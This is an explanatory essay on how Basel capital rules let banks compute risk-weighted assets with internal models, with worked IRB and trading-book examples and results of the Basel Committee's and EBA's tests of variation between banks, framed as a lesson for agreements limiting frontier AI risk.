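# Variation in bank risk-weighted assets under the Basel internal-model rules, and what it means for limits on frontier AI risk

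## How bank capital rules measure risk

The Basel rules for banks measure risk using risk-weighted assets (RWA), the total of a bank's loans and other exposures after each is multiplied by a percentage that reflects how risky it is. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its RWA. Large banks may calculate much of that total with their own models, so two banks with the same assets can report different RWA and face different capital requirements. An agreement to limit the risk from frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day, could have the same problem if it let developers or governments estimate the risk themselves.

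### Capital and the Basel Committee

A bank funds most of its lending with money it owes to others, chiefly deposits. The rest comes from its owners and is called capital, which equals the value of what the bank owns minus what it owes. When borrowers default, the loans lose value but the bank still owes its depositors just as much, so its capital shrinks by the amount of the loss. A bank with $2 million of loans and $130,000 of capital can therefore lose $130,000 before it owes more than it owns.

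Governments have a stake in bank capital because they insure deposits and lend to banks in trouble. *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a primer from the US Congressional Research Service, explains that capital makes a bank's owners bear losses before the public safety net does. Capital also limits how much a bank can lend, which is why legislators keep revisiting how much to require.

The international rules on bank capital come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set it up at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany and other disturbances in currency and banking markets. The committee now has 45 members, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions.

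Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force. Members decide by consensus and commit to putting the standards into their own law, where they may set stricter ones. The standards bind banks in a country only once that country has done so. A March 2025 report from the US Government Accountability Office, *Bank Capital Reforms*, found that the United States had still not implemented the standards that the Committee finished in 2017 and 2019.

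### The minimum ratio is also a ceiling

The capital ratio is a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets (RWA). The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, the text now in force, sets the minimum for total capital at 8%. At least 4.5 percentage points of that must be common equity, which is mostly shares and retained profits and absorbs losses best. The main buffer adds 2.5 percentage points on top of the minimum, and a bank that dips into it faces limits on dividends and share buybacks.

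A risk weight is the percentage at which an exposure counts towards risk-weighted assets (RWA). It differs from the capital requirement, which is a percentage of RWA. If a $100 asset has a risk weight of 20%, it adds $20 to RWA, and at a minimum requirement of 8% the bank needs $1.60 of capital for it.

Suppose a bank has made two loans of $1 million each, one to a large company without a credit rating and one to a family buying a house for about $1.4 million. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* gives the company loan a weight of 100%. The home loan gets a weight of 30% because it is between 60% and 80% of the property's value. The bank's RWA are $1.3 million, and it needs capital of 8% of that, or $104,000. If it has $130,000, its capital ratio is 10%.

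The 8% minimum also limits a bank's RWA to 12.5 times its capital (1 divided by 0.08). With $130,000 of capital, this bank may hold up to $1,625,000 of RWA, which is $325,000 more than it has now. At a weight of 30%, the extra $325,000 allows about $1.08 million of new home loans, which the bank can fund with deposits.

Now suppose the bank's supervisor lets it use its own model for home loans, and the model produces a weight of 15%. The loans and the capital are unchanged.

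| | Rulebook weight for home loans (30%) | Model weight for home loans (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| RWA of the company loan | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| RWA of the home loan | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Total RWA | $1,300,000 | $1,150,000 |
| Capital ratio with $130,000 of capital | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| Further home loans before the ratio falls to 8% | about $1.08 million | about $3.17 million |

The bank looks safer and can make almost three times as many new home loans, although the 8% requirement hasn't changed. (The example leaves out the buffers and the output floor, a later rule that limits how far models can lower a bank's total RWA.) A bank that made only one kind of loan could lend at most 12.5 times its capital divided by the risk weight, so halving the weight would double the limit. The Congressional Research Service notes that regulators can change required capital either by changing the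 ratio or by changing how banks calculate RWA. Where a bank's own model supplies the risk weight, the bank holds part of that second power, which gives it some control over how much it can lend.

A leverage ratio is a simpler rule that ignores risk and compares capital with total assets. The Basel rules now include one as a backstop. Used alone, it would encourage banks to take more risk, because a risky loan would require as much capital as a government bond and usually pays more. Risk weights remove that incentive only to the extent that they are accurate. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bought highly rated mortgage-backed securities partly because the securities paid more than other assets with the same weight, and these then suffered large, unexpected losses.

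### Two books and two ways to measure

The rules divide a bank's assets into a trading book and a banking book. The trading book holds assets the bank plans to resell soon, positions meant to profit from price movements, and hedges for these. Banks must value it every day at current prices. The banking book holds everything else, including loans to households and small firms, which a bank may not move into the trading book. The main risk in the banking book is credit risk, that a borrower fails to pay, while the main risk in the trading book is market risk, that prices move against the bank. The rules add a third amount to RWA for operational risk, such as fraud and failed systems.

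For both credit risk and market risk, a bank uses either a standardised approach or, if its supervisor approves, an internal model. A standardised approach takes the risk weights from the rulebook. For companies with an external credit rating, they range from 20% for the best ratings to 150% for the worst. For ordinary home loans, they range from 20% to 70%, depending on the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Two banks that classify the same loan in the same way will give it the same risk weight, but they will also give the same weight to two unrated companies of very different financial strength.

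The internal-model method for loans is the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. The bank sorts its borrowers into grades and makes up to three main estimates:

- Probability of default (PD) is the chance that the borrower defaults within one year. A PD of 1% means that the bank expects about ten defaults a year among a thousand such borrowers.
- Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the exposure that the bank loses if the borrower does default, after it has sold any collateral and recovered what it can. An LGD of 40% means a loss of 40 cents on the dollar.
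- Exposure at default is the amount the borrower will owe at that moment. For a credit line this can be well above today's balance, because firms in trouble tend to draw on the money still open to them.

The rules set a formula that turns these numbers into the requirement. Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CEPS, distinguish two versions of IRB. In the foundation version, the bank estimates only PD for its company loans and takes the other two values from the supervisor. In the advanced version, it estimates all three. For loans to individuals, every IRB bank estimates all three.

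For trading positions, the first models included in the rules estimate value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding over a stated period. If a portfolio has a ten-day VaR of $5 million at 99%, the estimated chance of losing more than $5 million over the next ten trading days is 1%. VaR does not measure how much more than $5 million the bank would lose in that 1% of cases.

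No country has to allow any of this. One that implements only the standardised approaches still complies with the Basel framework.

### How models entered the rules, 1988 to 2004

The first Basel accord used fixed risk weights, not banks' own models. The Basel Committee was worried that capital at the main international banks was declining, and the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s had added to that worry. Differences in national capital requirements also gave some countries' banks a competitive advantage. To address both problems, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. It set five risk weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. The weight was generally 0% for debt of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 20% for short-term claims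 on banks, 50% for home loans and 100% for loans to companies.

The Committee admitted that such weights involved "broad-brush judgements" and warned against using them to price loans. The weights required as much capital for a loan to a very sound company as for a loan to a risky one, which made the sound loan expensive to keep. Banks responded by packaging loans into securities, shifting positions into the trading book or moving them off the balance sheet, which regulators call regulatory arbitrage.

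The accord also covered only credit risk, while banks were trading more and more. In April 1993 the Committee proposed a standardised charge for market risk. Banks asked to use their existing models instead, and the Committee agreed. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) sets out the terms. A bank with an approved model had to compute value-at-risk (VaR) daily, at 99% confidence and for a ten-day price movement, using at least a year of past prices. Its capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average daily VaR over the last sixty business days. To put the charge on the same scale as the weighted loans, the bank multiplied it by 12.5 and added the result to its risk-weighted assets.

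The factor of three was contentious, and some respondents told the Committee that banks' models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Committee kept it, arguing that extreme price movements are more common than the usual statistical assumptions allow, that past prices can be a poor guide to future ones, and that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. The multiplier guards against all the models underestimating risk, but it does not reduce disagreement between them, because it also triples the difference between their estimates.

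The Basel Committee already knew in 1996 that banks' models might disagree. Its tests suggested that requiring a full year of price data could significantly reduce the differences in VaR between banks holding the same positions. It also wanted every bank with a model to be able to run it on a test portfolio, so that supervisors could check the results.

Basel II, which the Basel Committee published in June 2004, extended the idea to loans, still the largest source of risk for banks. Its capital chapter, *The First Pillar*, let banks choose between a standardised approach that relied on external credit ratings and the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. The Committee planned to multiply IRB results by a single factor, then estimated at 1.06, to keep capital across the banking system roughly unchanged while still giving banks an incentive to adopt the more advanced methods. It expected capital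 requirements to fall at some banks using IRB, and for the first years it set floors based on the 1988 rules.

### What models were for, and what they put at risk

The Committee gave two main reasons for allowing models. First, a bank that knows its borrowers and has years of data on them can distinguish levels of risk more finely than five risk weights allow, and if the capital requirement follows actual risk, the bank has less to gain from arbitrage. Second, allowing models would reward better risk management, because a bank needs good data and a proper rating system before a supervisor will approve its model. Arnal and Lannoo defend limits on models but still consider this incentive an advantage that a standardised approach cannot offer.

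However, a bank that calculates its own capital requirement has a reason to underestimate it, a conflict of interest that the Basel Committee's *The regulatory framework* (2013) openly acknowledges. To limit this problem, the rules require banks to use the same inputs and methods for their own risk management as for the regulator, on the reasoning that a bank will not want to deceive itself about its borrowers. This helps where a bank does run its business on those numbers, but the Committee still thought in 2013 that banks might have incentives to distort their models.

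The same paper names three aims that are in tension: risk sensitivity, comparability and simplicity. It uses risk sensitivity in two senses. A rule can be sensitive on paper, because it draws fine distinctions between exposures, or in its results, because it distinguishes in advance between sound banks and those likely to fail. Nobody can observe risk directly, so supervisors can judge the second kind only afterwards, and a rule may have much of the first kind but little of the second. Comparability means that two banks with identical risks have the same RWA, that a bank's RWA change only when its risks do, and that outsiders can understand any differences. Simplicity means a clear rule with few inputs and a calculation that a supervisor or auditor can easily check.

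The 1988 accord was simple enough that anyone could compare two banks' capital ratios, though the risk weights were so crude that the comparison might mean little. Internal models allowed finer distinctions between risks but made the calculation much more complicated. By 2013, a large international bank might use hundreds of models to calculate its capital requirement.

Internal models should make capital ratios more comparable than fixed weights do if every bank measures the same risk in the same way, because a riskier bank would then show higher RWA. If banks measure the same risk differently, the ratios become less comparable, and an outsider cannot tell whether a bank with lower RWA holds safer assets or uses a model that gives the same assets lower risk weights. The two are hard to separate using published accounts, because real banks never hold quite the same assets. Supervisors can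 separate them by asking several banks to calculate RWA for the same hypothetical portfolio.

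## How a bank's own estimates become a capital requirement

Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, every bank puts its estimates through the same formula. If two banks give the same loan different risk weights, their estimates must differ. The trading-book rules leave more to the bank. They specify which loss it must calculate, and the bank builds the model to do so.

### The agreed tolerance for failure

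A bank with thousands of loans loses money on some of them every year. It can forecast the average loss, called the expected loss, and covers it with the interest it charges and with provisions, which are amounts set aside for bad loans. In some years losses are far above the average. Interest cannot cover all of this excess, called the unexpected loss, so the bank also needs capital.

Holding enough capital to survive the loss of every loan would be wasteful, so the Basel Committee had to decide how often a bank's losses might exceed its capital. It settled on an average of once in a thousand years, a confidence level of 99.9%. In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Committee acknowledges that this level might seem high and gives two reasons for choosing it. Some of the capital that counts towards the 8% minimum absorbs losses less well than the rest,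 and a high level gives some protection against errors in the banks' estimates and in the formula.

The 99.9% is therefore an agreed tolerance for failure. It is fixed at the same level for every IRB bank, but each bank estimates the probability of default (PD) and, in the advanced version, the loss given default (LGD). A bank that exactly meets the requirement would run out of capital once in a thousand years only if its estimates and the formula's assumptions were correct, and nobody has the centuries of loan data needed to check this.

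### The formula for company loans

For a loan to a company that is not in default, the Basel Committee prescribes this calculation:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − exp(−50 × PD)) / (1 − exp(−50))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln(PD))²

K = (LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD) × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

Risk-weighted assets = K × 12.5 × EAD

The symbols have these meanings:

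- PD and LGD are the bank's inputs, written as decimals, so that 0.10% is 0.001.
- EAD is the exposure at default, in euros or another currency.
- M is the effective maturity in years, roughly the average time until the borrower's payments fall due.
- R is the correlation, which measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy, and w is the weight that makes R fall as PD rises.
- b controls the size of the maturity adjustment.
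- K is the capital requirement per euro of exposure.
- N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, is no greater than x. G is the reverse of N: it turns a probability back into a point on the curve. G(0.999) is about 3.09.
- exp and ln are the exponential function and the natural logarithm.

A loan with a PD of 0.10%, an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years illustrates the steps. The bank estimates an average PD under normal business conditions for each of its borrower grades.

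The formula first uses the bank's PD to calculate the correlation, R, which the bank does not choose itself. R falls from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest, and a PD of 0.10% gives 23.4%. It falls because data from supervisors in the Group of Ten countries suggested that weak firms more often fail for reasons specific to them. The same data suggested, less conclusively, that large firms depend more on the economy, so the rules lower R by up to four percentage points for companies with annual sales below €50 million.

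The next step is to find the default rate in a very bad year. The method builds on a 1974 model by the economist Robert Merton, in which a company defaults when its assets are worth less than the debt it has to pay. Oldrich Vasicek later extended this model to whole loan portfolios. In his version, the change in a company's asset value over the year is √R × Z + √(1 − R) × U, where Z is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and U is the company's own luck. Both follow the bell curve, and the company defaults if the total falls below G(PD).

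The Committee sets Z at −3.09, a level the economy falls below only once in a thousand years. At that value, the N(…) term in the formula gives the company's chance of default. For a company with a PD of 0.10%, that chance is 3.4%, about 34 times the normal rate.

Multiplying 3.4% by the LGD of 45% gives a loss of 1.54% of the exposure. The LGD must already reflect a downturn, when collateral may sell for less. The Basel Committee set a fixed formula for turning average PDs into downturn PDs. It considered doing the same for LGDs but decided against it because banks' methods for estimating LGD were still evolving. A bank that estimates its own LGD therefore also decides how much worse recoveries get in a bad year.

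The formula then subtracts the expected loss, which is 0.045% of the exposure (0.10% × 45%), leaving 1.49%. Earlier drafts of Basel II would have required capital for expected losses too. In the final version, a bank covers them with provisions, and if its provisions fall short, it must deduct the difference from its capital.

The maturity adjustment raises the capital requirement for longer loans, because the borrower has more time to deteriorate before it repays. The increase is larger for safer borrowers, whose credit quality has more room to decline. The adjustment factor is 1 for a one-year loan and 1.59 for a 2.5-year loan with a PD of 0.10%. The resulting capital requirement K for the 2.5-year loan is 2.37%, or about €23,700 if the loan is for €1 million.

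Finally, multiplying K by 12.5 gives a risk weight of 29.7%, so that 8% of the risk-weighted amount is exactly K.

The formula does not depend on the bank's other loans. The Committee designed it this way because calculating each loan's effect on a particular portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. The simplification holds only for a portfolio of many small loans, where the borrowers' individual luck cancels out and total losses depend only on the economy. A bank that has lent heavily to a few companies in one industry gets the same risk weights as a well-diversified one, so its supervisor has to ask for more capital separately.

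### One loan at two banks

Suppose Bank A and Bank B assess the same 2.5-year loan to a company with annual sales of €50 million. Bank A estimates a PD of 0.10% and an LGD of 45%. Bank B estimates 0.05% and 25%, the lowest values that the revised rules in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* allow for an unsecured company loan. Each bank has €8 billion of capital and makes only loans like this one.

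| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| LGD | 45% | 25% |
| Correlation | 23.4% | 23.7% |
| Default rate in a 1-in-1,000 bad year | 3.42% | 2.04% |
| Loss in that year | 1.54% | 0.51% |
| Expected loss | 0.045% | 0.0125% |
| Unexpected loss | 1.49% | 0.50% |
| Maturity factor | 1.59 | 1.75 |
| Capital requirement (K) | 2.37% | 0.87% |
| Risk weight | 29.7% | 10.9% |
| Maximum lending at an 8% ratio | about €337 billion | about €916 billion |

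These weights match those in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights*, an annex to the Basel II rules. For company loans with an LGD of 45%, the annex lists a weight of 29.65% at a PD of 0.10% and 19.65% at a PD of 0.05%. Scaling the second weight to an LGD of 25% gives 10.92%.

Bank B can lend 2.7 times as much as Bank A although both meet the same 8% minimum at the same 99.9% confidence level. (In practice the leverage ratio, the capital buffers and the output floor would stop both banks well short of these totals. The example also leaves out the 1.06 scaling factor planned for Basel II.)

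If the Committee had accepted one failure in a hundred years instead of one in a thousand, Bank A's risk weight would have dropped to about 10.2%, with the maturity adjustment unchanged. Bank B's lower estimates reduce its risk weight by almost as much, though no one agreed to a looser standard.

Bank B may be right, in which case its lower requirement is what the IRB approach is meant to produce. But a PD of 0.10% means one default a year among a thousand such companies, and a PD of 0.05% means one every two years, so it could take a long time to tell from the defaults which bank had the better estimate.

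The risk weight is proportional to LGD, because LGD multiplies everything else in the formula, so a bank that halves its LGD estimate halves its capital requirement. The weight rises less than proportionally with PD. Doubling the PD from 0.05% to 0.10% raises the weight by about half, and doubling it from 1% to 2% raises the weight by about a quarter, from 92.32% to 114.86%. A hundredfold increase, from 0.10% to 10%, makes the weight only 6.5 times as large. This is partly because the default rate in the bad year grows more slowly than the normal rate, falling from 34 times the normal rate at a PD of 0.10% to 14 times at a PD of 1%, and partly because the correlation and the maturity factor both fall as PD rises.

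The same percentage difference in PD estimates therefore affects risk weights more for very safe borrowers than for ordinary ones. Very safe borrowers also default least often, which is one reason banks' estimates differ.

### Foundation and advanced IRB

Bank B could use its own LGD only under the advanced version of IRB. In the foundation version, the rules set the LGD. Under Basel II it was 45% for an ordinary unsecured loan and 75% for a subordinated one, which the borrower repays only after its other debts. The revised rules keep 75% for subordinated loans and 45% for ordinary unsecured loans to banks and other financial firms, but lower the figure for ordinary unsecured loans to other companies to 40%. The rules also set how much collateral reduces the LGD. Foundation banks generally use a standard maturity of 2.5 years, while advanced banks calculate the maturity of each loan.

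If Banks A and B both used the foundation approach with an LGD of 45%, Bank B's risk weight would be 19.65% and it could lend about €509 billion. That is 1.5 times Bank A's limit instead of 2.7 times. The remaining gap comes entirely from the difference in PD. The common LGD makes the two results easier to compare, but it may be less accurate for either bank, since a bank that recovers more from its defaulted borrowers does not get a lower risk weight.

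For loans to individuals, the formula has the same core but no separate maturity adjustment. The correlation is 15% for home loans, 4% for credit cards and similar credit lines, and between 3% and 16% for other loans. These choices matter as much as the bank's own estimates. A home loan with a PD of 0.10% and an LGD of 45% has a risk weight of 10.69%, just over a third of the weight for a company loan with the same PD and LGD.

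The Committee set these correlations partly by finding values that would roughly reproduce the capital that large banks calculated for their own purposes. It also used supervisors' records of past losses. Banks' models therefore had some influence even on the part of the retail formula that the rules fix.

### Capital for trading positions

The trading-book rules in force when the Committee tested banks' models in 2013 had grown out of the 1996 value-at-risk (VaR) charge. During the financial crisis, most banks' trading losses had been far larger than the minimum capital for them. The Committee responded with two additions, stressed VaR and an incremental risk charge, which it set out in *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2011). For a bank with approval to use models for all its positions, the main calculation was:

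Capital = max(latest VaR, m × average VaR) + max(latest stressed VaR, s × average stressed VaR) + incremental risk charge

Here max means the larger of the two amounts in brackets, the averages cover the previous sixty business days, and m and s are multipliers. Banks that modelled certain complex credit products faced a further capital charge for them.

Banks still calculated VaR as a ten-day loss at 99% confidence. Stressed VaR was the same measure for the same positions, calculated with data from a twelve-month period of severe stress. The Committee suggested that a year including the losses of 2007 and 2008 would suit many portfolios. The bank chose the period and its supervisor had to approve it. Because the stress period stays in the calculation, the capital requirement falls less when markets are calm than it would under VaR alone.

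To calculate its capital requirement, a bank multiplied its average VaR and average stressed VaR by separate multipliers, then added its incremental risk charge. Supervisors set both multipliers at 3 or more, depending on how well they thought the bank managed its risks. They raised both by up to 1 if the bank did badly in backtesting, which compares its past VaR estimates with its actual profits and losses. For example, a bank might have an average VaR of €2 million, an average stressed VaR of €4 million and an incremental risk charge of €3 million. With both multipliers at 3, and no recent jump in either VaR measure, it would need €21 million (6 + 12 + 3). If its supervisor set both at 4, it would need €27 million for the same positions and model results.

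Supervisors used different multipliers. According to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), multipliers at the banks the Committee tested in 2012 ranged from 3 to 5.5. In 2013 they ranged from 3 to 4.2 for VaR and from 3 to 4.5 for stressed VaR. Some of the difference between two banks' requirements could therefore come from their supervisors' choice of multiplier.

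The incremental risk charge covered the risk that issuers of bonds and similar assets would default or be downgraded, which a ten-day measure largely misses. The bank calculated the loss over one year at 99.9% confidence, to match the standard for loans. It then used the higher of the latest result and the twelve-week average, with no multiplier above 1. Backtesting is little help with losses this rare. The Basel Committee accepts in its newer *Internal models approach* that standard backtests cannot properly validate a default model at 99.9% over one year.

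A bank had much more freedom here than under IRB. The rules set the confidence level, the holding period and the minimum multiplier, but not the type of model. A bank could apply past price movements to its current positions, simulate thousands of random ones, or calculate the loss from the variances and correlations of prices. It could also estimate a one-day loss and scale it up to ten days.

The newer rules replace VaR and stressed VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases during a period of stress, so the size of losses beyond the threshold now affects the capital requirement. They also assume a bank needs between 10 and 120 days to exit a position, depending on the market, and they have a separate charge for defaults.

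## Tests that gave banks the same trading portfolios

Investors had long suspected that banks with the same trading positions needed very different amounts of capital, but they could not confirm this from published accounts. *A slight oversight*, by the financial commentators Hay and Thal Larsen, compares two large European banks in December 2011. Risk-weighted assets (RWA) for market risk were equal to 10% of trading assets at BNP Paribas and 80% at UniCredit. The banks did not publish enough for an outsider to tell whether UniCredit held riskier positions, used a more cautious model or had a stricter supervisor.

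For its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013), the Basel Committee first compared the figures published by a selection of large banks. These varied considerably. The size and make-up of the banks' trading positions seemed to explain some of the variation, but the Committee could not tell how much of it reflected real differences in risk. So it also ran a hypothetical portfolio exercise, in which every bank measured the same invented positions.

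### How the exercise works

The organisers describe each position precisely enough for a bank to enter it into its own trading systems. Each bank then runs its models on the positions for a few weeks and reports value-at-risk (VaR), stressed VaR and the incremental risk charge. The organisers average each bank's results, apply the multiplier its supervisor set, and add up the capital it would need. Since the positions are identical, any difference between banks must come from the models, the data, the supervisors or a mistake.

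A bank that misreads the instructions measures a different portfolio from everyone else. To catch such mistakes, the organisers also ask each bank what the positions are worth at the start. If a bank's answer is far from the other banks' valuations, they ask the bank about it, and they may drop its results if it cannot explain or correct them.

The Committee ran the exercise twice. It published the Phase 1 results in January 2013 and the Phase 2 results in December 2013.

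### Phase 1 and the supervisors' share

In Phase 1, 15 banks from nine jurisdictions ran their models on 26 portfolios for 20 trading days. Most of the positions were simple. The banks calculated different capital requirements for a diversified portfolio of these positions, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far a typical bank was from the average) equal to 31% of the mean. According to Hay and Thal Larsen, at least one bank's requirement was more than twice another's.

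Supervisors caused some of this variation, because their multipliers ranged from 3 to 5.5. When the Committee set all the multipliers to 3, the standard deviation fell from 31% to 23% of the mean, so the multipliers accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Some supervisors had also restricted the models of every bank in their country, for example by not letting banks assume that different types of risk partly offset each other.

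Supervisors may be right to set a high multiplier when a bank's model is weak. But the Basel Committee found that supervisors usually kept their measures against individual banks secret, so investors cannot adjust for them.

### Phase 2

Phase 2 was larger and closer to real trading. Seventeen banks took part: four from the United States, two each from France, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and one each from Canada, Germany and Japan. They ran their models on 35 general portfolios in the first half of June 2013. Ten also ran them on seven portfolios of complex credit products. In September, international teams of supervisors visited six of the banks to find out why the results differed.

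Of the general portfolios, 28 each contained a single trading strategy, such as a position in gold or a bet on Google's share price. The other seven combined these strategies. Portfolio 29 contained only the simpler ones, and portfolio 30 contained all 28. The Basel Committee calculated the capital requirements for portfolios 29 and 30, first with the banks' actual multipliers and then with every multiplier set to 3.

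| | Portfolio 29, actual multipliers | Portfolio 29, all at 3 | Portfolio 30, actual multipliers | Portfolio 30, all at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest requirement | €8.6m | €8.0m | €6.3m | €6.3m |
| Highest requirement | €18.5m | €18.5m | €19.7m | €19.7m |
| Mean | €13.2m | €12.3m | €14.3m | €13.4m |
| Standard deviation | €3.14m | €3.14m | €3.75m | €4.07m |
| Standard deviation as a share of the mean | 24% | 26% | 26% | 30% |

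The highest capital requirement for portfolio 30 was 3.1 times the lowest. With €19.7 million of capital, the bank with the highest requirement could hold the portfolio once, while the bank with the lowest could hold three such portfolios and report about the same capital ratio.

Setting the multipliers to 3 reduced the variation in Phase 1, but in Phase 2 it slightly increased the variation relative to the mean. Lower multipliers reduce capital requirements, so the mean fell by 7% for portfolio 29 and by 6% for portfolio 30. The standard deviation hardly changed for portfolio 29 and rose by 8% for portfolio 30.

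The reason is that, on balance, the higher multipliers applied to banks whose models gave lower results, which brought those banks closer to the rest. The highest requirement for each portfolio stayed the same when all the multipliers were set to 3, so the bank with that requirement must already have had the minimum multiplier. In Phase 2, the supervisors' multipliers therefore slightly offset the differences between the models' results, whereas in Phase 1 they had added to them. The range of multipliers was also narrower in 2013. The Committee concluded that the vast majority of the variation in Phase 2 came from the freedom that the rules gave banks in building their models.

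### Single positions and whole portfolios

Banks' estimates differed widely even for very simple positions. One portfolio consisted only of futures on the FTSE 100, the main index of the London stock market, and the highest VaR for it was three times the lowest.

Results usually varied more for complex positions. For example, banks disagreed more about inflation swaps than about ordinary interest rate swaps. Exceptions included a complicated option on European shares, for which results were among the least variable of the equity portfolios.

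Banks' results varied less for diversified portfolios than for single strategies. If a bank's model treats FTSE futures unusually, the effect can be large in a portfolio that contains nothing else, but it is much smaller in a portfolio of 28 strategies. A model may also give a high result for one strategy and a low one for another, so some of the differences cancel out. The Committee considered the diversified results the most important, because regulators generally set capital requirements for the trading book as a whole.

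Combining positions adds another source of variation between banks. Positions rarely all lose money on the same day, so a portfolio's VaR is normally lower than the sum of the VaRs of its parts. The diversification benefit is this reduction as a share of the sum. For portfolio 30, it ranged from 60% to 87% for VaR and stressed VaR, and from 31% to 79% for the incremental risk charge. If the separate VaRs add up to €10 million, a 60% benefit leaves a VaR of €4 million, and an 87% benefit leaves €1.3 million.

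### The modelling choices that mattered

To find out which choices caused the variation, the Committee tested whether banks that made a particular choice tended to get higher or lower results. Seventeen banks are too few for firm statistical conclusions, so the Committee let expert judgement overrule the test, and its ranking of the causes is partly informed opinion.

How much price history a bank used and whether it gave recent days more weight both had a strong effect on VaR. A bank that uses one year of prices drops a turbulent month from its calculation after a year, while a bank that uses several years still counts it. Giving recent days more weight has much the same effect as using a shorter history.

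The other was how a bank combined general risk, which comes from movements in the whole market, with specific risk, which comes from the individual company or issuer. Suppose a bank estimates a VaR of €3 million for general risk and €4 million for specific risk. It gets a total of €7 million if it adds them, but €5 million (the square root of 3² + 4²) if it assumes that the two risks are independent and follow a bell curve.

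Whether banks scaled up a one-day VaR or estimated ten-day losses directly mattered less. Many banks scaled, multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16. Scaling gave higher figures in both phases, but the Committee thought this was due to market conditions at the time and might not always hold.

In Phase 2 the Committee also measured the combined effect of some of these choices. It asked each bank for the daily profits and losses that each portfolio would have made over a year. It then calculated VaR from these figures, using the same length of history, the same scaling to ten days and the same way of finding the 99% threshold for every bank. This removed about a third of the variation. The other two-thirds remained because the banks disagreed about how much the same positions would have made or lost on past days.

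The important choices for the incremental risk charge were the correlation between issuers, their probabilities of default (PDs) and the type of model. Some banks used a table of the chances that an issuer moves from one credit rating to another. Others modelled changes in credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand from a risky borrower. Downgrades caused more of the variation than defaults did. National rules also added to the variation, since some jurisdictions let banks leave government bonds out of the calculation.

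After Phase 1, the Committee suspected that the charge varied so much because of its extreme confidence level of 99.9%. In Phase 2 it asked banks to recalculate the charge for their largest diversified portfolio at the lower level they used for VaR. The results were not materially different, so the confidence level was probably not a major cause. The charge varied less in Phase 2 than in Phase 1. Banks' methods may have converged, but Phase 1 also included models that supervisors had not approved for setting capital.

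By the time the Phase 2 results appeared, the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) had proposed limits on most of these choices. For example, banks would have to weight all past observations equally and could not use a probability of default below 0.03% in their default models.

### A hundredfold difference

Banks disagreed most about the seven correlation portfolios. These contained hedges and slices of the credit risk on a pool of companies, and their value depended on how likely the companies were to default together. Most of the ten banks were winding down this business, which dated largely from before the 2008 crisis. The rules required a separate model to estimate its losses over one year at 99.9% confidence.

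One of these portfolios contained a slice that would lose money only after about 13 companies in the pool had defaulted. The contract had about 18 months left to run. Supervisors had approved all of the models that the banks used. Three banks took into account that the contract would have only six months left at the end of the simulated year, leaving little time for further losses. Their results were between 12% and 23% of the median. Most of the other banks valued the contract as if it would still have 18 months left, and one of them reported almost 13 times the median, more than 100 times the lowest result.

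A minimum charge was supposed to limit how low such results could go, but it varied even more than the models did, because the banks calculated it from their own estimates for loans.

### What the tests leave open

The Committee stressed that the tests show potential rather than actual variation. A real trading book contains far more positions than any test can include, and a bank may have built its model around products that the tests leave out. The tests also omit some supervisory measures, because supervisors calculate them from the bank's real portfolio.

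The tests also do not show which bank is right, and the Committee did not try to judge any bank's modelling choices. A bank in the middle of the range is not necessarily more accurate than one at the edge, because most of the models could share an error, as they did before the financial crisis.

The Committee also did not say how much variation would be acceptable. It wanted some diversity in banks' models, because the financial system could become less stable if every bank measured risk the same way. But it thought too much variation would undermine trust in capital ratios and give some banks an unfair advantage.

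### European tests since then

The European Banking Authority runs a similar exercise every year. Its latest report, *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), covers all 43 EU banks with approved models for market risk, across 13 countries. The banks valued 105 instruments in February 2025, and in June they reported the risk of portfolios built from those instruments.

The EBA measures variation by interquartile dispersion. It ranks the banks' results, takes the values a quarter and three-quarters of the way up, and divides their difference by their sum. If these values are €86 and €114, the dispersion is 14% (28 divided by 200). This measure ignores how extreme the results in the top and bottom quarters are, and the EBA removes outliers before calculating it, so the EBA's percentages are not directly comparable with the Committee's. If the results followed a bell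 curve, a dispersion of 14% would correspond to a standard deviation of about 21% of the mean.

| Average interquartile dispersion | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 18% | 27% | 21% | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| Stressed VaR | 29% | 31% | 28% | 21% | 21% | 27% |
| Incremental risk charge | 49% | 43% | 45% | 42% | 44% | 43% |

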